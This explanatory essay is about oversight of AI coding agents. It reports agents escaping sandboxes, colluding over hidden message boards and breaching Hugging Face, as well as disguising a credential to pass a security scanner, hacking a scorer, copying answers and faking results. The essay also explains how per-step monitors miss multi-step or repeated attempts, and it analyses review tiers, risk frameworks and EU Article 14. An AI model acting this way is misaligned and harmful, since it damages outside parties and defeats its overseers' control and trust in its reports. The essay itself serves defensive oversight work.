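In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the credential and carried on, telling the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

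The same could happen on the slow web service. Suppose the engineer has told an agent to leave account balances alone. The agent reads a settings file, writes a speed test that uses the database login it found there, runs the test on live data and saves the output for comparison. Each of these actions might pass a check on its own, but together they copy customers' balances into a test file.

An agent that keeps trying is also more likely to get past a check that judges each attempt separately. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent made ten different attempts and the check had an independent 89% chance of stopping each, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%, compared with 11% for a single attempt. A monitor with a record of the first nine refusals should be able to judge the tenth attempt easily.

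False alarms also add up over long runs. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, an agent that took 5,000 harmless actions would set off about 20 false alarms, enough for auto mode to bring back its approval prompts.

OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole sequence for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs.

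Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low-severity, but gives no rates. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out before running. The low-severity rating therefore depends on a lucky timeout, which the safeguards didn't cause. Replays also can't show how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure.

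When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. That day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI was not monitoring in this way, had broken into another company.

### About 700 agents attack Hugging Face

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet.

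Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

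Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They gained control of some of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

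An incident like this becomes more likely as more agents run. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 in 2,000 for a developer running five and 86% for a company running 20,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, by the same reasoning as for Hive's clean merges.

The agents also influenced one another. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. Because one agent's discovery changed the behaviour of hundreds, a supervisor who estimated the risk by watching agents one at a time would have missed this effect.

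Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and continued. Some agents asked each other for permission. One asked on the message board whether to email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and didn't send the email because another agent vetoed it. The agent that vetoed the email would count as an approver under Feng and colleagues' definition of a user.

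The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of those reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or that they had no way to report. A company could at least give its agents a way to do so, though that wouldn't help with an agent that sees no reason to report.

Human supervisors would have struggled to follow all this by reading the transcripts. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but say they can't rule it out.

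### Two weeks between an alert and the breach

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. These dates come mostly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | An internal OpenAI team noticed |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
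| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service they had taken over | Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Began new test runs | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
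| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders investigated another alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| 23–29 July | None recorded | OpenAI shut down the research models involved and related versions |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert fits "failed to act on" better. The on-call staff had traced the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the software service to exchange messages. They had the authority to recommend stopping but decided it wasn't necessary. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. They dealt with a security hole, but the tests resumed within two days with agents that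 were just as inclined to look for another.

A human on the loop therefore needs a rule for when to stop the work, and OpenAI's new rules include one. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when they needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, much as a level 4 car pulls over without waiting for its driver.

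OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this claim knowing what to look for. The same team had also seen an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test run.

OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

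The evidence about what people knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour within dates that OpenAI set, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

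### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

The delay was longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June, and the access was discovered in August. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agents gained access.

These two delays need different remedies. Better monitoring would shorten the first. The second began after somebody already knew about the incident, so a deadline for telling the affected system's owner would shorten it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in itself.

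At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even a supervisor who checked on them every morning could have noticed nothing wrong until they already had that control. OpenAI stopped the test nine days after the break-in began.

### Withdrawing autonomy after harm

In September OpenAI restricted its agents more broadly. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites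 over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions can be read as staged oversight working as intended, and a company that never withdrew autonomy would be more worrying. In staged oversight, a team gives an agent more freedom step by step, with a different form of checking at each step, and takes the freedom back if the agent misuses it. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited group, found problems, paused, added safeguards and restored only limited access. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it.

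A less generous reading is that most of the withdrawals came only after the agents had done something they shouldn't, and sometimes after outsiders were harmed. This reading seems more accurate for July, because OpenAI had enough information in June to stop the test. The Astra decision is the best evidence for the generous reading, because it was based on test results.

The breach also undermines an assumption behind staged oversight, that early mistakes do little harm. ExploitGym was supposed to be the safe stage for learning what a model can do before anyone relies on it, but the agents had fewer safeguards there than they would have had in a released product. The failure harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The harm agents can do depends on what they can reach, even before deployment.

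Restoring autonomy needs as much care as withdrawing it. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July after fixing the weakness it had found, without establishing why the agents had looked for one. It tested its long-running model more carefully, by replaying the earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. A stronger test would also include failures that the people who built the safeguards hadn't seen.

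### Whether agents can be supervised like employees

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, August 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that employers already know how to delegate work to people whose interests may differ from theirs, and that the same methods should work on AI agents. For example, companies give employees keys only to the rooms they need, review their code, and release it to a few users first. Lee thought some of this would be easier with agents, because a company can run a separate copy of the agent for each task, in a sandbox with only the necessary files.

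Lee often didn't understand what he was approving in Claude Code's permission prompts, so he began granting blanket permissions. His experience is consistent with later data on approval fatigue. He preferred sandboxes, and claimed that with one in place "you don't need to closely monitor the agent's actions". The user can wait for the result and, if it is unsatisfactory, delete the sandboxed copy and try again.

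The July breach is strong evidence against this claim. OpenAI's agents were in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they got out through a software service that many of them shared. Lee could fairly reply that OpenAI hadn't applied his principle strictly enough, because it had given many agents the same credentials for the service. Most of OpenAI's security fixes, such as narrower access and stronger isolation, are the kind he recommends. But the company now assumes that any single barrier may fail, which is a reason to monitor what happens behind it.

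Judging an agent only by its result can also reward the wrong behaviour. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. OpenAI found that the agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full credit.

Reading the agent's log afterwards is better, but the log has to be accurate. Agents faked results in at least 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases they found were small experiments, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Still, someone in the observer role would want a log that the agent can't alter.

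The comparison with employees is weakest where supervision depends on colleagues. If 700 employees joined in breaking into another company, it's hard to believe none of them would tell a manager. Employers benefit from this without planning for it, because employees have different consciences, friends outside work and a fear of prosecution. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Some of these agents gave up their own chance of finishing a task to help the others cheat, so the threat of deletion might not have deterred them.

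Lee expected some organisations to supervise agents badly and learn by trial and error. He was arguing mainly against the idea that delegation inevitably leads to an AI takeover, and the incidents don't settle that question. They support his advice about limiting access, but not his view that limited access makes close monitoring unnecessary.

### What carries over to ordinary coding tools

OpenAI's July incident happened under very different conditions from those of an engineer using a coding agent to add a cache. The attacking agents had a hacking task, unusually large budgets and none of the usual safeguards. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. Some of OpenAI's other incidents also happened in training or testing, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

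OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, Codex's standard instructions and setup cut the models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its earlier level. It also found that Codex's automatic reviewer, which plays a similar role to Claude Code's classifier, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run it checked. These are the company's own figures, but it is plausible that both safeguards reduce the risk.

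Yet the remaining 5% or so of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The behaviour had also appeared earlier, in a task that didn't involve hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way around the block, and tried and failed to break through it to the internet.

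Engineers give agents impossible tasks by accident too. The slow web service might be slow because of a partner company's system that the agent isn't allowed to touch, so no change to the code would meet the target. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they were allowed to work. Engineers can reduce the pressure on an agent to look for a solution outside its sandbox by setting a time limit and telling it that "this can't be done from here" is an acceptable answer.

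## Oversight set by the consequences of an error

An agent that stays within its limits can still write faulty code, and some faults do far more harm than others. A mistake in a log message might waste a few minutes, while one in payment code can take money from customers. A team can therefore base the amount of checking for each task on the harm an error could do, instead of moving all its work to the next maturity level at once. The same agent might then change the log message without supervision but need two approvals to change the payment code.

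### Three tiers for a regulated bank

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, which Kang published in June 2026, applies this idea to coding agents in regulated industries such as banking. Kang argues that reviewing everything uses up the time that agents save, while reviewing nothing leaves a bank unable to show its regulator that anyone was in charge. The framework therefore describes each coding task in four ways:

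- **Regulatory impact:** whether the code affects a "strategic" function, meaning one that the regulator wants people to oversee. The Bank of Thailand, whose 2025 policy is Kang's main reference, includes approving loans, new accounts and transfers.
- **Customer proximity:** whether customers use the code directly, depend on it indirectly or never come near it.
- **Reversibility:** whether the bank can undo the change without harming customers.
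- **Data sensitivity:** whether the agent works with regulated personal data.

A program then goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Code for a strategic function goes to tier 1, the strictest.
2. Code that customers use directly goes to tier 2.
3. Code that customers depend on indirectly goes to tier 2 if it involves personal data or the bank can't undo it.
4. If the program isn't confident about its description of the task, the task goes to tier 1.
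5. Code that connects directly to a strategic function goes to tier 1, and code that connects through other code goes to tier 2.
6. Everything else goes to tier 3.

| Tier | What the person does | What the bank keeps on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then checks the evidence and authorises the release | Her name, the times of her reviews, her reasons, any changes she made and a signed authorisation |
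| 2 | Approves the release, after the agent has written and tested the code | The agent's steps, test and security results, and her approval |
| 3 | Nothing before the release; handles problems that monitoring finds afterwards | Test results, the release and the monitoring data |

Kang calls tier 2 "human-over-the-loop", but a person who has to approve each release is still in the loop.

### A loan threshold and a retry

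Two of Kang's examples, set in a fictional bank, show how far apart the tiers are. In the high-impact example, an agent has to lower the threshold for approving a loan. Lending is a strategic function, so the first rule puts the task in tier 1. The agent stops and hands control to a person, who reviews its approach and might ask what happens to applications already in progress. Once the reviewer approves, the agent writes and tests the code. The reviewer then examines the results and signs the authorisation. Kang puts the process at about four hours, not counting the 72 hours of close monitoring that follow.

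The low-impact task is to add retry logic to the bank's pipeline, the software that tests and releases its code, so that the pipeline repeats any step that fails. Customers never use the pipeline and the bank can easily undo the change, so the change falls into tier 3. The agent writes, tests and releases it in about eight minutes without anyone's approval.

But the second change may be more harmful. Suppose a test detects a certain fault half the time. If the pipeline runs the test once, half of the changes with that fault get through, but if it can retry a failed test twice, 88% do. Some of those changes could be to the loan code, so a mistake in an internal tool can do as much damage as a mistake in lending. Kang's fifth rule would catch this only if the bank's map of its software recorded that the loan code depends on the pipeline for its tests.

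### Gaps in the procedure

Kang claims that uncertainty always leads to stricter oversight, and that raising a task's risk never lowers its tier. The published procedure contradicts both claims. If the program is unsure about an internal task, the fourth rule assigns it to tier 1. A task that customers use directly doesn't reach that rule, even if the program is equally unsure about it, because the second rule has already assigned it to tier 2. Exposing code to customers can therefore reduce the oversight it gets.

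Kang describes tier 3, the bottom tier, as for tasks with low risk in all four respects, but the procedure puts every task there that doesn't fit another tier. An internal job that permanently deletes employees' personal records could therefore run without approval, because it isn't strategic and no customer depends on it.

Both faults are easy to fix if the program applies every rule, keeps the strictest result, and has an extra rule for internal work that nobody can undo. A confident mistake is harder to deal with, as Kang acknowledges, because the program will send a wrongly described task to the wrong tier without warning. Kang sensibly recommends running the program alongside human judgement for a while before letting it decide anything.

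A type of task can also move to a lighter tier after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes and the compliance staff agree. It moves back immediately after an incident. As Hive's first week showed, 20 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which might be tolerable for a retry but not for a loan. Reviewers who approve changes without checking them would also meet the 5% condition. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which could expose this.

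### An evaluation on paper

Kang compared the framework with 18 requirements in the Bank of Thailand's policy and found that it addresses all 17 that apply to software development. No regulator has confirmed this, and addressing the requirements does not guarantee complying with them. There is also no evidence yet from any bank's experience to support the framework.

Kang also estimates that the tiers preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without oversight. For the middle estimate, Kang assumes that 70% of tasks are in tier 3 and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in tier 1 at 55%, for a weighted average of 91%. All the inputs are guesses, so the result mainly shows that strict oversight reduces overall speed only slightly if few tasks need it.

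The averaging also slightly overstates the overall speed. A hundred tasks that would each take an hour at full speed would take 113 hours at these speeds, which is 88% of full speed. Under Kang's most cautious assumptions, the same correction lowers the figure from 84% to 78%. The main conclusion still holds, but the figure would be much lower for a bank where half the code is strategic.

### Rating the agent instead of the task

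A company can also rate the agent as a whole. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, how many people a mistake could affect, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, how sensitive its data is and whether it controls other agents. The assessor also picks a level on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at level 5, where the user only observes.

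This rule is meant to stop several low scores from hiding a serious one, a problem Ortolano also saw in maturity models. In one example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42 but counts as high-risk because it handles regulated data. ARC still calculates the average, but it never changes the outcome, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low risk from medium. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything, and a single 2 is enough to make it medium-risk.

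The resulting ratings are strict. Even an autocomplete tool that can only suggest code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and can see confidential source code. A coding agent connected to live systems would normally be high-risk, which calls for controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval.

ARC works for deciding whether to adopt an agent, but it is too coarse for deciding how to review each change. An agent with access to the loan system has the same rating whether it corrects a spelling mistake or changes who gets a loan. A bank could use ARC to decide what the agent may access, then use something like Kang's tiers to decide how to review each task.

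ARC also gives an agent the lowest autonomy score if a person must approve every action. A company can therefore improve its agent's score by adding approval prompts, even if its staff don't read them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and one of their examples illustrates the problem. They give a transaction agent that executes purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, a score the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Under the rubric, full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would make the agent high-risk instead of medium-risk. They present the scores as illustrations and report no trial in which different people rated the same agent.

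### When a review is worth its cost

Tiers approximate a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that a change contains an error, r the chance that a review catches it, and L the loss if the error goes uncaught. The review prevents an average loss of r × p × L, so it is worth doing when that exceeds its cost.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's changes contain an error and that a review catches half of those errors. If an error would cost $200, reviewing a change is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $200, or $2. If an error would cost $100,000, the same review is worth $1,000. If the review takes half an hour of an engineer's time, at a cost of $50, she should review the change where an error would cost $100,000 and leave the other to the tests.

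The answer depends heavily on r:

| Chance that review catches an error | Value when an error costs $200 | Value when an error costs $100,000 | Smallest loss that justifies a $50 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 14% | $0.56 | $280 | About $17,900 |
| 5% | $0.20 | $100 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $0.04 | $20 | $250,000 |

The 14% is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. A careful code review should do better, but few teams have measured what share of problems their own reviews catch.

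In the bottom row, the review isn't worth $50 even for the change that could lose $100,000. That change still carries an average loss of $2,000, so the team needs a different safeguard. For example, the bank could apply the new loan threshold to 1% of applicants at first. If that cut the possible loss to $1,000, the average loss would fall to $20, provided somebody noticed the error before the bank extended the change to everyone else.

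Reviewing changes in which an error would cost little can also lower r for those in which it would cost a lot. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. The team that receives forty changes a day has five hours to review them. If an error would cost $100,000 in two of the changes and $200 in each of the others, spending seven and a half minutes on every change and catching 10% of errors is worth about $415 a day. Spending half an hour on each of the two high-cost changes, catching half of their errors and skipping the other changes is worth $2,000 a day and takes one hour.

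A single value for r can mislead, because reviewers may catch cheap errors and miss expensive ones. Suppose half the errors in a type of change cost $1,000 and half cost $199,000, so the average is still $100,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of the cheap ones and 10% of the expensive ones still catches half of all errors, but her review is worth $208 instead of $1,000. A team that measures r should therefore test its reviewers on the kinds of mistake it most needs to catch.

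The same arithmetic can combine the consequences of an error with an agent's record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends human checks that depend on an action's risk and reversibility and that developers can relax as an agent proves reliable. If reviews catch half of all errors, a $50 review of a change where an error would cost $100,000 is worthwhile until the agent's error rate falls below 0.1%. By the earlier calculation for Hive, establishing that the rate is that low takes nearly 3,000 clean merges. For the $200 change, the same review is worthwhile only if more than half of the agent's changes contain an error.

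Averages are a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company. They also leave out harm to other people unless the company chooses to count it. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose a house, while the bank loses only some interest. A bank that counts only its own losses will review too little, which is one reason for the law to require oversight.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

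The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the company that provides such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
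- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The law also requires oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. For some uses of biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The category therefore includes an AI system that assesses loan applicants but not the cache for the slow web service, which is ordinary software even if an AI wrote it.

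Article 14 covers oversight of a system while it is in use. At the bank, the staff who can question or overrule a credit score provide that oversight. The article doesn't specify how closely an engineer must read the code that an agent writes for the scoring system. Kang presents tier 1 as corresponding to Article 14, but the match is loose because the framework governs how a bank develops its software, not how the software behaves afterwards.

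None of these rules apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rules for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

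When the rules apply, a provider will have to make effective oversight possible, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. It requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, though being aware of the bias doesn't necessarily enable them to resist it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021, revised 2022) had already argued that such rules require more than people can do. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

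Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies still make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. That official is in what Elish called a "moral crumple zone."

An experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports his first point. Seeing a model's score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because participants anchored on the score.

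The policies Green studied concern officials making decisions about people. Unlike those officials, an engineer can run the code, test it on old data and undo many mistakes. Green was also discussing the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The current Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, which gives some protection against blaming the person overseeing it. But this doesn't resolve his main objection, because requiring a capable overseer doesn't ensure that one is available.

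*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that when agents ask their users for approval, the users become overseers as well. The engineer who wants the new loan threshold released by Friday may also have to decide whether it is safe. Kang bars an agent from approving its own code, but doesn't explicitly bar the engineer who requested the code from approving it.

Green proposes that institutions justify their oversight before relying on it. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

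A bank could adopt the demand for evidence without requiring a public vote to change its code. Before counting tier 1 approval as a safeguard, it could plant errors in changes to the loan code and measure how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 5%, the signed authorisation mainly establishes who will be blamed for errors.

### Supervising rules instead of changes

Another response to Green is to stop asking people to judge every change. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, suggests that engineers supervise agents as managers supervise a department, by setting goals and rules, watching a dashboard and stepping in when something goes wrong. In one of its examples, instead of reading 200 daily logs, a developer gets an alert only if the agents' success rate drops below 98%.

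This can make supervision worthwhile where individual reviews aren't. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes that each have a 2% chance of a $200 error. Reviewing each change would cost $50,000 and prevent at most $4,000 in losses. If an engineer instead spends a few hours writing a rule that every price change must clear the cache, and the rule prevents half the errors, it avoids $2,000 in losses.

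A bad rule affects every change made under it, so rules need strict review. By this reasoning, the retry logic and any file of instructions for the agents belong in tier 1. A project that lets its agents rewrite their own guidance, as KubeStellar did, delegates its most consequential decisions to them.

One weakness of dashboards, according to Data Governance, is that they reveal individual harm late. Suppose the web service handles 100,000 orders a day, and a cache fault gives the wrong price on all 1,500 orders from one small country. Every customer in that country is affected, but the success rate is still 98.5%, so an alert set at 98% never triggers. A separate alert for each country would catch the fault, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

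Even a quick alert helps only if the team can still undo the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent takes irreversible actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore emphasises setting conditions in advance, including which events require a person to step back in. The bank, for example, might require approval before an agent changes the loan threshold by more than a few points. Supervising the rules thus works best when errors are minor or reversible, and the rules can require a person to make the remaining decisions.

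Writing the rules also addresses Green's concern about blame better than reviewing does, because the person who writes them has real control over what the agents may do. But she needs to understand the system well enough to write good ones. Thoughtworks recommends that engineers regularly leave the dashboard and read some of the agents' code. At a 2% error rate, an engineer who reads ten random changes a week will encounter an error about once every five weeks. If she recognises half of them, she will catch one about every ten weeks. That is far too slow to protect customers, but it may be enough to show her that a rule no longer fits the code.
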